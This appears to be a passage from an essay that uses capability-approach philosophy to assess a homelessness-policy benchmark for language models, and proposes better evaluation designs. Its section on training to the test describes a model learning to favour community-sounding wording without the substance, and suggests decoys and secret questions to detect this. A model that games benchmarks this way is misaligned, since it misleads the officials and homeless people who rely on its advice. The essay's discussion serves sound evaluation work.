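Nussbaum argues that the capability approach gives no basis for condemning any injustice until someone specifies which capabilities matter, because one person's freedom often limits another's. For example, rich people's freedom to make large political donations reduces some of the worth of poor people's votes, and a government cannot redistribute any land if landowners are free to keep all of it. A society that promised its citizens only "freedom" would have no way to settle such conflicts.

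At a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, Sen replied that freedom is always good in itself, although people can misuse it. He compared it to male strength, which is good even though some men use it to beat women. Nussbaum was not satisfied, because some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. A landlord's freedom to turn away everyone who pays with a rent voucher is a less extreme case. Anyone who wants to abolish that freedom has already decided that a tenant's access to housing matters more than a landlord's choice of tenant.

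Nussbaum also argues that a claim of justice can be justified before the public agrees with it. Gandhi and Martin Luther King made justified demands long before most people accepted them. This matters for homelessness because the public often looks down on homeless people. A town meeting might list clean streets but leave out affiliation for rough sleepers.

Sen's answer is that public reasoning requires more than a vote. A claim has to survive open, well-informed discussion, which should include views from outside the society. A town meeting that excluded rough sleepers would not qualify. But someone then has to judge whether a discussion was open and informed enough, and they need a further theory to do that.

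Distinguishing the capability approach in general from particular theories that use it resolves part of the disagreement. Robeyns points out that no single list could suit every use of the approach, from measuring poverty to writing a constitution, so Sen is right not to attach one to the approach as a whole. But a theory of justice does need a selection of capabilities, and the remaining dispute is whether philosophical argument can settle that selection or the public must.

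Nussbaum (2014) compares the demands of her list to those of a well-written national constitution. She justifies items partly by looking at what happens to people who lack them. For example, the damage that sexual violence does to women's lives shows why the law should protect bodily integrity. An evaluator could similarly justify items on a homelessness list by looking at what people lose when they live on the street.

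A weakness of the homelessness benchmark is that Le Coz and colleagues use the list to describe which of four local policies a judge prefers, which is quite different from stating what every government owes its citizens. A list can be excellent for a constitution and still divide housing policies badly, so by Sen's reasoning, the benchmark needs its own justification for using the list.

### Whose voices shaped it

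The political philosopher Susan Okin objected in 2003 that Nussbaum's list owed too little to the poor women in India whom Nussbaum had met and written about. Okin thought the more detailed wording reflected the life of a highly educated Western woman with artistic interests and a religion of her own choosing. Under senses, imagination and thought, for instance, the list mentions "religious, literary, musical" works. Okin's objection is a reason to ask whether people in shelters would describe a decent life in those terms, and what they would mention first. The item may still belong on the list, since they may care a great deal about music.

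The philosopher Alison Jaggar criticised how Nussbaum justifies the list. According to *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory*, Nussbaum relies mainly on considered intuitions about what is good for people, with a fair procedure for forming preferences as additional support. Jaggar argued that neither method is adequate for an ethics meant to apply worldwide. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, her main complaint is that Nussbaum neglects unequal power. The Diversity Reading List describes her article as asking whether Nussbaum covertly assumes her own moral authority.

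The worry about authority is clearest when somebody disagrees with the list. If a woman says she has no interest in political participation, a theorist can reply that hardship has taught her to want less. That may be true, since people do adapt to what they lack. But if the theorist always gives this reply, no one's testimony can count against the list.

Nussbaum has revised the list in response to criticism, which is some evidence that she does not treat disagreement this way, but she still decides which criticisms to accept. The discourse-ethics defence would keep her capabilities but justify them through discussion among the people concerned. That is a better answer to Jaggar, although it cannot justify the list until someone holds the discussion.

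For homelessness, a practical way to reduce both risks is to ask people who have been homeless and now have a home, since they can compare the two from experience. They are less likely than current shelter residents to have forgotten what homeless people go without, and they know more about homelessness than a philosopher does. Evaluators would still need to check their views against those of people on the street, because people who have found homes may be unusual in other ways.

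### Paternalism and cultural bias

A fixed list can also seem paternalistic. According to *Quality of life in a broader perspective*, a study of a social care questionnaire, Sen worries that a universal list lets other people decide what makes someone's life go well.

Nussbaum mainly defends her list by arguing that it guarantees opportunities and leaves people free to ignore them. The Amish, a Christian community in the United States, believe it is wrong for them to take part in political life. Nussbaum says they can still support everyone's right to vote, but compulsory voting would violate their beliefs. A Roman Catholic can endorse the list without thinking any less of the Church's authority. Even a woman who believes women should live in seclusion can endorse these opportunities for all women and use few of them herself.

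Nussbaum takes this strategy from John Rawls. People with different religions, or none, accept the list for political purposes only, and each connects it to their own beliefs about the meaning of life. She contrasts this approach with John Stuart Mill's liberalism, which holds that freedom and personal autonomy are essential to a good life for everyone. Mill's view implies that a devout person who follows religious authority is living badly. Nussbaum wants a government to avoid that judgement as long as the person has basic opportunities and can leave.

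The strategy makes the list less partisan, but I doubt it makes the list neutral. Practical reason, as Nussbaum defines it, involves "critical reflection about the planning of one's life", and she thinks it should shape how governments provide all the other capabilities on the list. A community that teaches obedience might find this harder to accept than a right to vote, which its members need never use.

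Sen and Nussbaum largely agree about the related charge of cultural bias. Nussbaum words the items generally enough that Germany, for example, might reasonably restrict speech more than the United States does. She also offers the list as a basis for persuasion and would allow sanctions or military force only in response to very grave crimes.

Sen rejects the idea that freedom and rights are purely Western values. The Mughal emperor Akbar defended religious freedom in India while the Inquisition was still active in Europe, where Giordano Bruno was burned at the stake in 1600. Nelson Mandela wrote that he first learned about democracy as a boy at local meetings in South Africa, where everyone who wanted to speak could. These examples are good evidence that ideas of freedom have roots in many places, but weaker evidence that all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities matter equally everywhere.

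The bias may even run the other way. *An initiative to develop capability-adjusted life years in Sweden (CALY-SWE)* describes Sen and Nussbaum as writing mainly with low-income countries in mind. Its researchers selected capabilities for Sweden with a Delphi panel, in which participants answer questions in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The paper describes emotions and leisure as quite far from the decisions Swedish society makes collectively. That is plausible for most Swedes, but a shelter that separates couples affects their emotions directly. A list that suits a country's general population may therefore leave out something important to its homeless people.

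Nussbaum's list is worded generally enough that the homelessness benchmark could apply it to places with different local concerns. Le Coz and colleagues say the experts took account of local causes of exclusion, such as ethnicity in South Africa and membership of a religious minority in South Bend. Nussbaum's affiliation item covers discrimination on both grounds.

### Claassen's defence of philosophers' lists

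Claassen (2011), in *Making Capability Lists*, takes Nussbaum's side against the view that only democratic deliberation should select capabilities. His argument has four steps.

He first separates two kinds of objection to a philosopher's list. One is that the philosopher may not know what matters to people, and the other is that the philosopher has no right to decide for them, even if the list is correct. Interviews with homeless people could show a researcher what matters to them, but that knowledge alone would not give the researcher the right to decide for them.

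Claassen then argues that the democratic position also depends on philosophy. People who want the public to decide need a theory of democracy that covers who may take part and how to reach a decision. In a city-wide vote on homelessness, the people with most at stake would be a tiny minority, and some might not be registered to vote. A rule guaranteeing them a hearing would be sensible, but it would presuppose the importance of political participation, which is already on Nussbaum's list.

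Claassen next claims that a philosopher's list does not bypass democracy. The philosopher makes a proposal, and the public can adopt it, change it or ignore it. He even considers this more respectful of democracy than Sen's position.

That reply works well for a book but less well for a benchmark, because a benchmark's list can influence a public service without anyone voting on it. Suppose a city buys the model with the best-looking capability profile, or a developer trains a model to get a better profile. Nussbaum's priorities, as interpreted in the benchmark's labels, would then affect the advice officials receive, though most residents would never have heard of the list. For Claassen's defence to apply, the city would have to publish the list and let people challenge it before using the results.

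Claassen ends by noting that philosophers who carefully connect their lists to public debates and other evidence may, ironically, attract more political criticism than those who don't. One likely reason is that they seem to be speaking for the public. Researchers who build benchmarks face the same risk. Advice from two experts in a city can make the scenarios more realistic, but it doesn't entitle the researchers to say that the city endorses the list.

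### The homelessness benchmark and Robeyns's criteria

Robeyns takes a position between Sen's and Nussbaum's. In a 2003 article on gender inequality, she rejected a definitive list and proposed five criteria that any selection of capabilities should meet. The criteria apply to how a list is made and don't dictate what goes on it, so different projects can meet them with different lists.

**Explicit formulation.** Researchers should state their list openly, then discuss and defend it. *Constructing Well-Being and Poverty Dimensions on Political Grounds* finds that most studies of poverty and well-being do not explain their choice of dimensions. Le Coz and colleagues do better by printing the ten capabilities in full and explaining that the framework, unlike a list of material resources, makes each policy address an aspect of human flourishing. This is a good reason to prefer capabilities to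 resources, but it does not explain why they chose these ten.

**Methodological justification.** Researchers should explain how they produced the list and why the method suits their purpose. Le Coz and colleagues adopted a ready-made list, so Okin's and Jaggar's objections to that list also apply to their benchmark. But using an existing list meant that they could not adjust it to produce a more striking difference between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and others can compare the results with questionnaires based on the same ten capabilities. The paper would meet this criterion more fully if it gave these reasons for using the list.

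**Sensitivity to context.** The list should be as general or as detailed as its use requires. Ten broad items suit a constitution, but they are too broad for the Barcelona scenario, where three of the four options could reasonably share one label. Robeyns's list for gender inequality would not solve this problem, because it has a single item for shelter and environment that would cover nearly every housing option. A list made for homelessness policy might instead divide housing into privacy, security of tenure and closeness to friends.

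The scenarios and policies are all in English, although many residents of Barcelona, Johannesburg and Macau mainly use other languages. This limits who can notice that a scenario has misrepresented their city or that the list has missed something. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and recommend that future benchmarks use local languages.

**Different levels of generality.** A project that measures something or recommends policies should first draw up an ideal list, then a practical one that allows for limited data and resources. Comparing the two shows what the researchers had to leave out. Le Coz and colleagues used all ten capabilities for the labels, but their simulation of Barcelona omits several, including practical reason, which in Sen's terms gives them a weight of zero. If the paper had included both lists, anyone reading that GPT-4.1's policies came out slightly ahead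 would have clearly seen that the simulation omitted these capabilities.

**Exhaustion and non-reduction.** The list should include every important capability, and no item should be reducible to the others. Some overlap is acceptable. Life and bodily health overlap heavily in the benchmark, since a policy that prevents deaths on the street usually protects health as well. Omissions are harder to judge, and people who have been homeless are best placed to identify them.

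Le Coz and colleagues consulted experts who are scholars working in or closely with non-profits. The paper reports no ranking by people who are or have been homeless. Its recommendations for future work call for a wider range of non-profits and experts, but do not mention homeless people themselves.

Non-profit staff can pass on much of what their clients tell them, and may know more than their clients about costs and regulations. But they also have their own interests and habits, and a charity that runs training courses may value training more than its clients do. If experts favour practical reason because their organisations teach skills, the benchmark cannot show whether a model that disagrees with them is closer to what homeless people want or further from it.

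Consultation is clearly possible, because Greenwood and colleagues developed their questionnaire with users of homeless services. Researchers could ask current and former shelter residents to read ten scenarios in their own language, rank the options and name anything important that the options and capabilities leave out. Comparing their rankings with the experts' would show how well the experts can represent the residents' views.

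Following Robeyns's criteria might not change the list much. The course notes in Pomona College's *Capabilities and Gender* observe that her procedure produced a list close to Nussbaum's, and that both philosophers present proposals to highly educated audiences and revise them after criticism. The similarity could mean that careful people tend to converge on the same capabilities. It could also mean that both lists were shaped by the same sort of audience, in which case consulting a different audience would be a more informative test.

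### What happens when a benchmark adds faith

A benchmark from outside the capability approach shows how much a result can depend on a single item. Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 language models on 1,229 questions across seven dimensions of human flourishing: good character, personal relationships, happiness, a sense of meaning, health, financial stability and faith. The best models scored 72 out of 100, but no model reached an acceptable level in every dimension. The researchers single out faith, character and meaning as particularly weak.

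The first six dimensions come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. He chose five because almost everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake. He added financial stability because it supports the other five. He regards a religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like family, work or education, not a component of it.

Hilliard and colleagues added faith as the seventh. Gloo, a technology company that works with churches, directed the research. The researchers cite studies by the Barna Group, which researches faith and culture, that found that people who were grounded in faith and actively connected to a church tended to do better in many areas of life. They also point out that spiritual beliefs are central to millions of lives, and that for religious people, communion with God is often part of flourishing.

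The Barna findings are a weak reason for a separate faith dimension. If faith improves people's health and relationships, the benchmark already covers those benefits under its health and relationships dimensions. The researchers also cite an international study in which happiness was highest among groups such as the married and the retired, yet they do not propose marriage or retirement as a dimension. The argument that faith is part of what flourishing means to believers is stronger, because it treats faith as an end in itself. But many people have no religion, so faith fails VanderWeele's test that almost everyone must want it.

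The effect on a model's score can be large. Two hypothetical models illustrate this, using the geometric mean, which is how the benchmark combines its dimensions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each of the first six dimensions | 80 | 76 |
| Score on faith and spirituality | 40 | 70 |
| Overall score without faith | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| Overall score with faith | 72.5 | 75.1 |

Model A is better on VanderWeele's six dimensions and Model B is better on all seven. Neither model has changed a single answer.

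Adding a dimension can also affect how answers on other subjects are scored. The judges are language models that act as experts in each dimension, and they may score an answer on any dimension they consider relevant. Advice about debt could therefore gain or lose points for what it says about faith.

A later version of the benchmark scores answers from a Christian standpoint. Suppose a grieving person asks for help, and a model suggests talking to friends, seeing a counsellor or praying. A judge who values spirituality in general might be satisfied, while a Christian judge might want the answer to put God first. A church choosing a chatbot for its members has good reason to care about that difference, but a city shelter that serves people of many faiths and none needs another standard.

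Hilliard and colleagues believe their seven dimensions can win broad agreement across cultures and religions. But they say the dimensions may apply differently in different cultures, and they leave this question outside the benchmark's scope.

Nussbaum's list protects religious exercise under "senses, imagination and thought" and liberty of conscience under "practical reason". Both are opportunities, so they belong equally to someone who joins a religion and someone who leaves one. A model that helped one shelter resident find a place to pray and another avoid compulsory prayers would serve the same capability. A benchmark that rewarded only encouraging faith would credit the first answer but not the second.

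Researchers can test how much a result depends on the list by removing one dimension at a time and recalculating the scores. In the invented example, Model B stays ahead if they remove any one of the first six dimensions but falls behind if they remove faith. Anyone choosing between the two models would then know that the ranking depends on whether faith belongs on the list.

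## Using capability labels as a benchmark for AI models

Whichever list an evaluator adopts, people will want to use the results to compare models. If one model chooses affiliation options in 30 per cent of the homelessness scenarios and another in 15 per cent, a city official cannot conclude from these percentages alone that the first model gives affiliation a higher priority, agrees more with experts, or gives better advice.

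### Construct validity and three uses of a score

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts AI benchmarks with rulers and scales, because benchmarks are supposed to measure abstract qualities that have no agreed unit.

Many benchmark builders give little evidence that their benchmarks are valid. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

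*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) separates four levels of measurement: a broad idea, a precise definition of it, a test, and the individual results. Wallach, Desai and colleagues think AI researchers often skip the definition. In the homelessness benchmark, the broad idea is that models prioritise some capabilities over others, the test is the set of labelled scenarios, and the results are the options that models pick. The definition is incomplete because, although Nussbaum describes each capability in detail, Le Coz and colleagues do not define what it means for a model to prioritise one. It could mean choosing that capability more often than chance, sacrificing a lot of another capability for it, or bringing it up without being asked, and a model might do only one of these.

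*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) adopts the psychologist Samuel Messick's view that researchers should validate the conclusions they draw from a score, not the test itself. On this view, the same benchmark can support one conclusion well and another badly.

| Use of the score | Example | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a model's priorities | "GPT-4.1 favours bodily health over affiliation" | The capabilities explain the choices, and the model would show the same preference in other settings |
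| Measuring agreement with experts | "GPT-4.1 agrees with local experts half the time" | These experts and scenarios represent the people and decisions that the reader cares about |
| Grading a model | "GPT-4.1 gives affiliation too little weight" | Someone has defended a standard for how much weight is right |

### What a choice reveals about priorities

GPT-4.1 may have chosen the monitored parking lot in South Bend because it prioritizes safety, or because it failed to infer that a room would keep people safe for longer. A capability profile would be the same in either case.

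*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) found a confusion of this kind in BBQ, a popular test of social bias. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues ranked 53 models on dozens of benchmarks and compared the rankings. On average, the ranking by BBQ accuracy had a correlation 0.15 higher with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests.

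Researchers could run the same check on a capability test. They would rank many models by how often each chooses affiliation, then see which existing benchmarks rank them similarly. If the closest matches were reasoning tests, the affiliation score might reflect how well models work out consequences. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher would only need to run the new test on some of the same models. The check cannot prove that a test is valid, because general ability may affect scores on many benchmarks.

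The format can also create a preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract and then to decide dilemmas involving those values. When the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, they did so at least 48 per cent of the time, and in some cases always. Leaving out these neutral answers made the models' abstract rankings better predictors of their forced choices. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did, and the correlation often fell to zero or below.

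A benchmark that always requires a choice cannot distinguish a firm priority from a random pick. A charity could accept the answer "it depends how many families are sleeping outside", and might learn more from it than from an option number.

### Advice without a menu

Officials often ask open questions, such as how to spend 24 million euros on housing. A model might choose a community land trust whenever one is listed as an option but never propose one itself. Its benchmark score would then overstate how often it would suggest a land trust to city officials.

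Researchers disagree about how multiple choice changes models' answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which cultural preferences became stronger once models could answer freely, another in which answers were fairly consistent across formats, and a third in which multiple-choice answers looked close to random after corrections for the order and labels of the options. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that is more relevant to GPT-4.1's preference for physical safety. In that study, models moved from "protective" towards "personal" values when they did not have to choose between two options. If housing advice follows the same pattern, GPT-4.1 may favour safety less when it writes its own proposals.

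Free-form answers are harder to score. *D2VBench* (2026) notes that people often disagree about whether a model's reasoning about values is reasonable. An AI grader is cheaper, but Desai and colleagues found that free-form benchmarks graded by a language model tended to rank models similarly even when they were supposed to measure different things. When they compared these benchmarks with all the others, a shared scoring method, unlike a shared subject, predicted similar rankings. A capability test with one AI grader could therefore rank models by how well they suit that grader.

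An evaluator could ask the model for open advice first, then give it the four options in a separate conversation. If the model proposes peer support and shared housing in its open advice but chooses dormitories from the four options, reporting only the choice would be misleading.

### Disagreement is not an error rate

Measuring agreement with experts is the easiest of the three uses to justify, as long as the claim is limited to the experts consulted. If a charity trusts a particular adviser, it may reasonably want to know how often a model would give the same recommendation. A claim about experts in general needs a panel of more than two people per city.

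Le Coz and colleagues told the experts that there was no single correct answer, so the experts' rankings are not an answer key. GPT-4.1 matched the experts' top choices 52 per cent of the time across the three cities, but this does not mean it was wrong the other 48 per cent of the time. If the experts were scored against each other in the same way, they would have an error rate of 60 per cent.

Le Coz and colleagues nevertheless move from description towards grading. They report a "systematic divergence" between the experts and GPT-4.1, then conclude that models seem not to "sufficiently consider" capabilities such as affiliation, compared with the experts. They do not specify how much consideration would be enough. GPT-4.1's policies even did better on belonging in their simulation, though the simulation is crude, so a reader who wants a grade has to decide which of the two comparisons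 to rely on.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles. Only 27 per cent came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The paper also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system to harm that users later experienced. A capability profile has both weaknesses, because nobody has said what share of a model's choices should restore affiliation or shown that people fare better when that share is higher.

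One defensible standard is how a policy affects people. If researchers followed the residents of two housing programmes and found that one left many more of them isolated and no better off in other ways, it would be a mistake to recommend that programme to a similar city. Evidence this clear is rare, so it could support only some of the benchmark's questions.

Another standard is that a model should reject options that are clearly worse than an alternative, which can be judged without agreeing on how to weight the capabilities. For example, two shelters might cost the same and offer identical beds and meals, but one admits couples together and the other separates them for no reason. A model that recommends the second shelter has made an error under any plausible weighting. A test of such questions would be easy to grade but would leave out the dilemmas that make policy difficult.

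### GPT-4.1 as author and test subject

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the benchmark and was also the main model tested on it. Le Coz and colleagues say this involves "no circularity", because ranking a fixed set of policies is a different task from writing them.

They are right that the homelessness benchmark avoids the most obvious kind of circularity. If GPT-4.1 had written both the questions and the correct answers, it would have been scored against its own answers. But the benchmark has no answer key, and the experts ranked the policies independently, so GPT-4.1 could not raise its agreement with them simply by having written the text.

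GPT-4.1 could still have influenced the choices through its writing. If it tends to describe health policies in concrete detail and community policies in vague phrases, any reader might prefer the health policies. GPT-4.1 might rank them even higher than most readers would because the detailed text resembles what it would generate. It also wrote the policy options, so if it rarely produced a good affiliation policy, it would have had few good ones to choose from. Both effects could distort its capability profile even though ranking and writing are different tasks.

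Evidence from translation suggests that a model can have an advantage on a benchmark it wrote. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 each write test texts, translate all the texts and grade the translations. On average, every model ranked itself first on its own benchmark. To isolate the effect of writing the texts, they also had an independent program grade the translations. GPT-4.1 still ranked about 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts, compared with 0.29 when it also did the grading.

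The comparison with homelessness is loose because some translations are better than others, while the homelessness benchmark records preferences. Xu and colleagues also worked mainly with languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which models write repetitively, and they expect the effect to be much smaller in languages that models handle well. The homelessness scenarios are in English. The translation results are therefore a reason to check the capability profile, but they don't prove it wrong.

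For such a check, people who work in homeless services and a model from another developer could each write new options for every scenario. GPT-4.1 and several other models would then choose from these two sets and from GPT-4.1's original options. Suppose GPT-4.1 picks a policy about life or health in 50 per cent of scenarios when it wrote the options and 35 per cent when people wrote them, while another model's figures are 40 and 38 per cent. GPT-4.1's drop would be 13 points larger, which would suggest that it responds to something particular to its own writing.

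With 160 scenarios in each set, the standard error of that 13-point difference would be about 8 points if the choices were independent, so chance could explain it. Researchers could get a more precise answer by having someone else reword the same policies, so that each scenario serves as its own comparison. Rewording tests only the effect of style, so they would still need the human-written options to find out whether GPT-4.1 had left out good policies.

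### Training to the test

Developers often use benchmark scores to decide which version of a model to release. Bean and colleagues warn that this can undermine a benchmark even when everyone acts in good faith. The model's training data may have included the questions, and developers who repeatedly try to raise a score end up selecting methods that suit that particular test.

A capability benchmark would be easy to satisfy superficially. A developer might reward a model for choosing the options that experts preferred, many of which mention peer support, participation or community. The model could then learn to favour those words without learning which policies help people stay in touch with their friends. It might recommend a 200-bed shelter on an industrial estate and add that the city should "foster a sense of community". A coder might well give this answer an affiliation label, although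 the residents would be no less isolated.

Listing priorities in a model's instructions may not fix this either, since the model can still fail to act on them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its instructions before it decided the dilemmas. A few models then made choices that fitted their rankings better, but many did worse.

Evaluators can use decoys to test whether a model is responding to a policy's wording rather than its effects. One option might be called "Community Renewal Village" but house people 20 kilometres from anyone they know. The other, "Rent Arrears Fund", would let them keep their homes and neighbours. A model that has learned to look for the word "community" will tend to choose the village. Keeping some questions secret also helps, since developers cannot train on scenarios they have never seen. Le Coz and colleagues plan to publish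 their whole benchmark, which makes their work easier to check but leaves no secret questions for later tests.

### Other ways to judge policy advice

**Blind ranking by experts.** *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (Ke, Zhou and Zhao, 2025) compared AI models with researchers on social security policy in China. Ke, Zhou and Zhao removed the recommendations from ten papers in a leading Chinese journal, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 each write new ones based on the remaining text. For each paper, three experts ranked the original recommendations and the two AI-written sets without knowing who had written them, and commented on the strengths and weaknesses of each. The experts received no criteria, so that they could raise whatever they thought important.

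DeepSeek-R1 came first for nine of the ten papers and GPT-4o came last for nine. The human authors usually came second. They came first for a paper on families caring for disabled elderly people, where they treated the whole family as the unit of policy. GPT-4o suggested more care services and more respect for elderly parents, but did not account for China's shortage of three million care workers.

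DeepSeek-R1's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If all three sets had been equally likely to win, it would have come first at least nine times in only about 1 in 2,800 such studies. It is less clear why the experts preferred its proposals. They praised the specific measures and numerical targets, such as lower pension contributions for delivery riders who earn less than 60 per cent of the local average wage, but criticised the proposals as expensive and hard to implement. They may have given more weight to detail than to whether a city could carry out the plans.

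The formatting may also have helped DeepSeek-R1. The models wrote bullet points and the human authors wrote paragraphs, so Ke and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to condense the human text into bullet points. Other experts checked that the meaning was unchanged, but shortening may have made the human proposals seem less thorough. Training on Chinese material may explain DeepSeek-R1's advantage over GPT-4o, as Ke and colleagues suggest, but DeepSeek-R1 is also designed to reason at length before it answers. A comparison of two models cannot separate these causes.

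Ke and colleagues summarised the experts' comments under the eight most common strengths and eight most common weaknesses. These include cost, speed, coordination between departments and the range of people covered. None concerns whether recipients would be lonely, humiliated or able to plan their own lives. An open ranking, even by experts, can therefore miss what a capability test measures.

**Matching official recommendations.** *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) collects 493 recommendations from 110 official and charity reports on British care homes, American foster care and British child protection. Three models were given the evidence behind each recommendation and wrote their own. Experts then rated a sample of GPT-4o's recommendations.

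On a scale from 1 to 3, GPT-4o scored between 2.79 and 2.86 for relevance to the evidence, but between 2.46 and 2.55 for its match with the official recommendation. For example, a child protection review found that a diagram of the family's relationships would have helped staff understand the case, but the official recommendation was a short briefing on professional curiosity and acting on gut feelings. A model's recommendation to draw such diagrams would fit the evidence well but match the official recommendation badly.

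This method uses real cases and free text, which the homelessness benchmark lacks. However, Edwards and colleagues say that official recommendations are often poor, so closely matching them is not always good. Experts judged about 60 per cent of GPT-4o's recommendations practical enough to act on. No automatic score agreed closely with the experts' ratings, so the method still needs human raters.

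**Cost-benefit analysis** estimates a policy's effects, puts a price on them and subtracts the cost. It gives evaluators a clear standard and forces them to consider money and time, which capability labels omit. In the first Barcelona scenario, each voucher costs at most 40,000 euros, or 20,000 a year if it lasts two years. A land trust flat costs 480,000 euros, or 16,000 a year if it lasts 30 years. Ignoring interest and upkeep, the flat becomes cheaper per year than a voucher at that maximum cost after 24 years. If a model recommends vouchers and an expert recommends the trust, the reason may therefore be the model's shorter time horizon rather than a different view of affiliation.

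The standard is only as good as the prices. An analyst can estimate what a hospital admission costs, but must price the loss of a friend indirectly. Leaving friendship out because it is hard to price will favour policies that protect the body. Reporting the cost per person who reaches each threshold would avoid pricing friendship, but someone would still have to weigh the thresholds against one another.

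### A stronger capability test

The following design combines these methods to test, in one city, the claim that a model's advice helps homeless people keep or build relationships in which others treat them as equals.

1. **Collect 100 real decisions.** Charities and people who have been homeless would describe choices that local services faced recently, in the city's own languages. They would also write the options, including any that a model would be unlikely to think of. Half the decisions would stay secret. With 100 decisions, a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points.
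2. **Add questions with known flaws.** Twenty would include an option that is worse than another for some capability and better for none. Another 20 would use decoys with attractive names.
3. **Ask in two formats.** The model would first give open advice. In a new conversation, it would choose from the written options or answer that it depends, and say on what. Researchers would repeat each question with the options in a different order. For survey questions, Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, recommends dozens of samples, because the way researchers prompt a model can make its values look more or less human than they are.
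4. **Recruit two panels.** Twelve practitioners and twelve people who have been homeless would each read 25 decisions, so that every decision has three readers from each panel. They would rank the options and the model's open advice without knowing who wrote them, and explain their rankings in their own words. Only then would they estimate what each policy would do to each capability. This order lets them raise concerns that are missing from Nussbaum's list, and the estimates help to separate different values from different forecasts.
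5. **Use outcomes where they exist.** For some decisions, researchers will have followed the people affected. The evaluators would hide those results from the model and the panels, then check whose forecasts were closest.
6. **Report each result separately.** A single total would mix errors with disagreements. Each figure should have a margin of error, and the report should state which conclusion it supports.

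The table gives invented results for two models.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an option that was worse for some capability and better for none | 5% | 5% |
| Agreed with a panellist's top choice | 45% | 62% |
| Mentioned community or belonging in open advice | 40% | 90% |
| Gave open advice that panellists expected to preserve people's relationships | 35% | 36% |
| Chose the decoy | 15% | 60% |

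Model B scores much higher on agreement, but it is misled by most of the decoys, and the panellists do not expect its advice to preserve relationships any more often than Model A's. Model B has probably learned to recognise the language of affiliation. A city might still prefer it for help choosing from options written by its own staff, after checking that the options' titles do not mislead it. These results give a city no reason to pay more for Model B if it wants new proposals.
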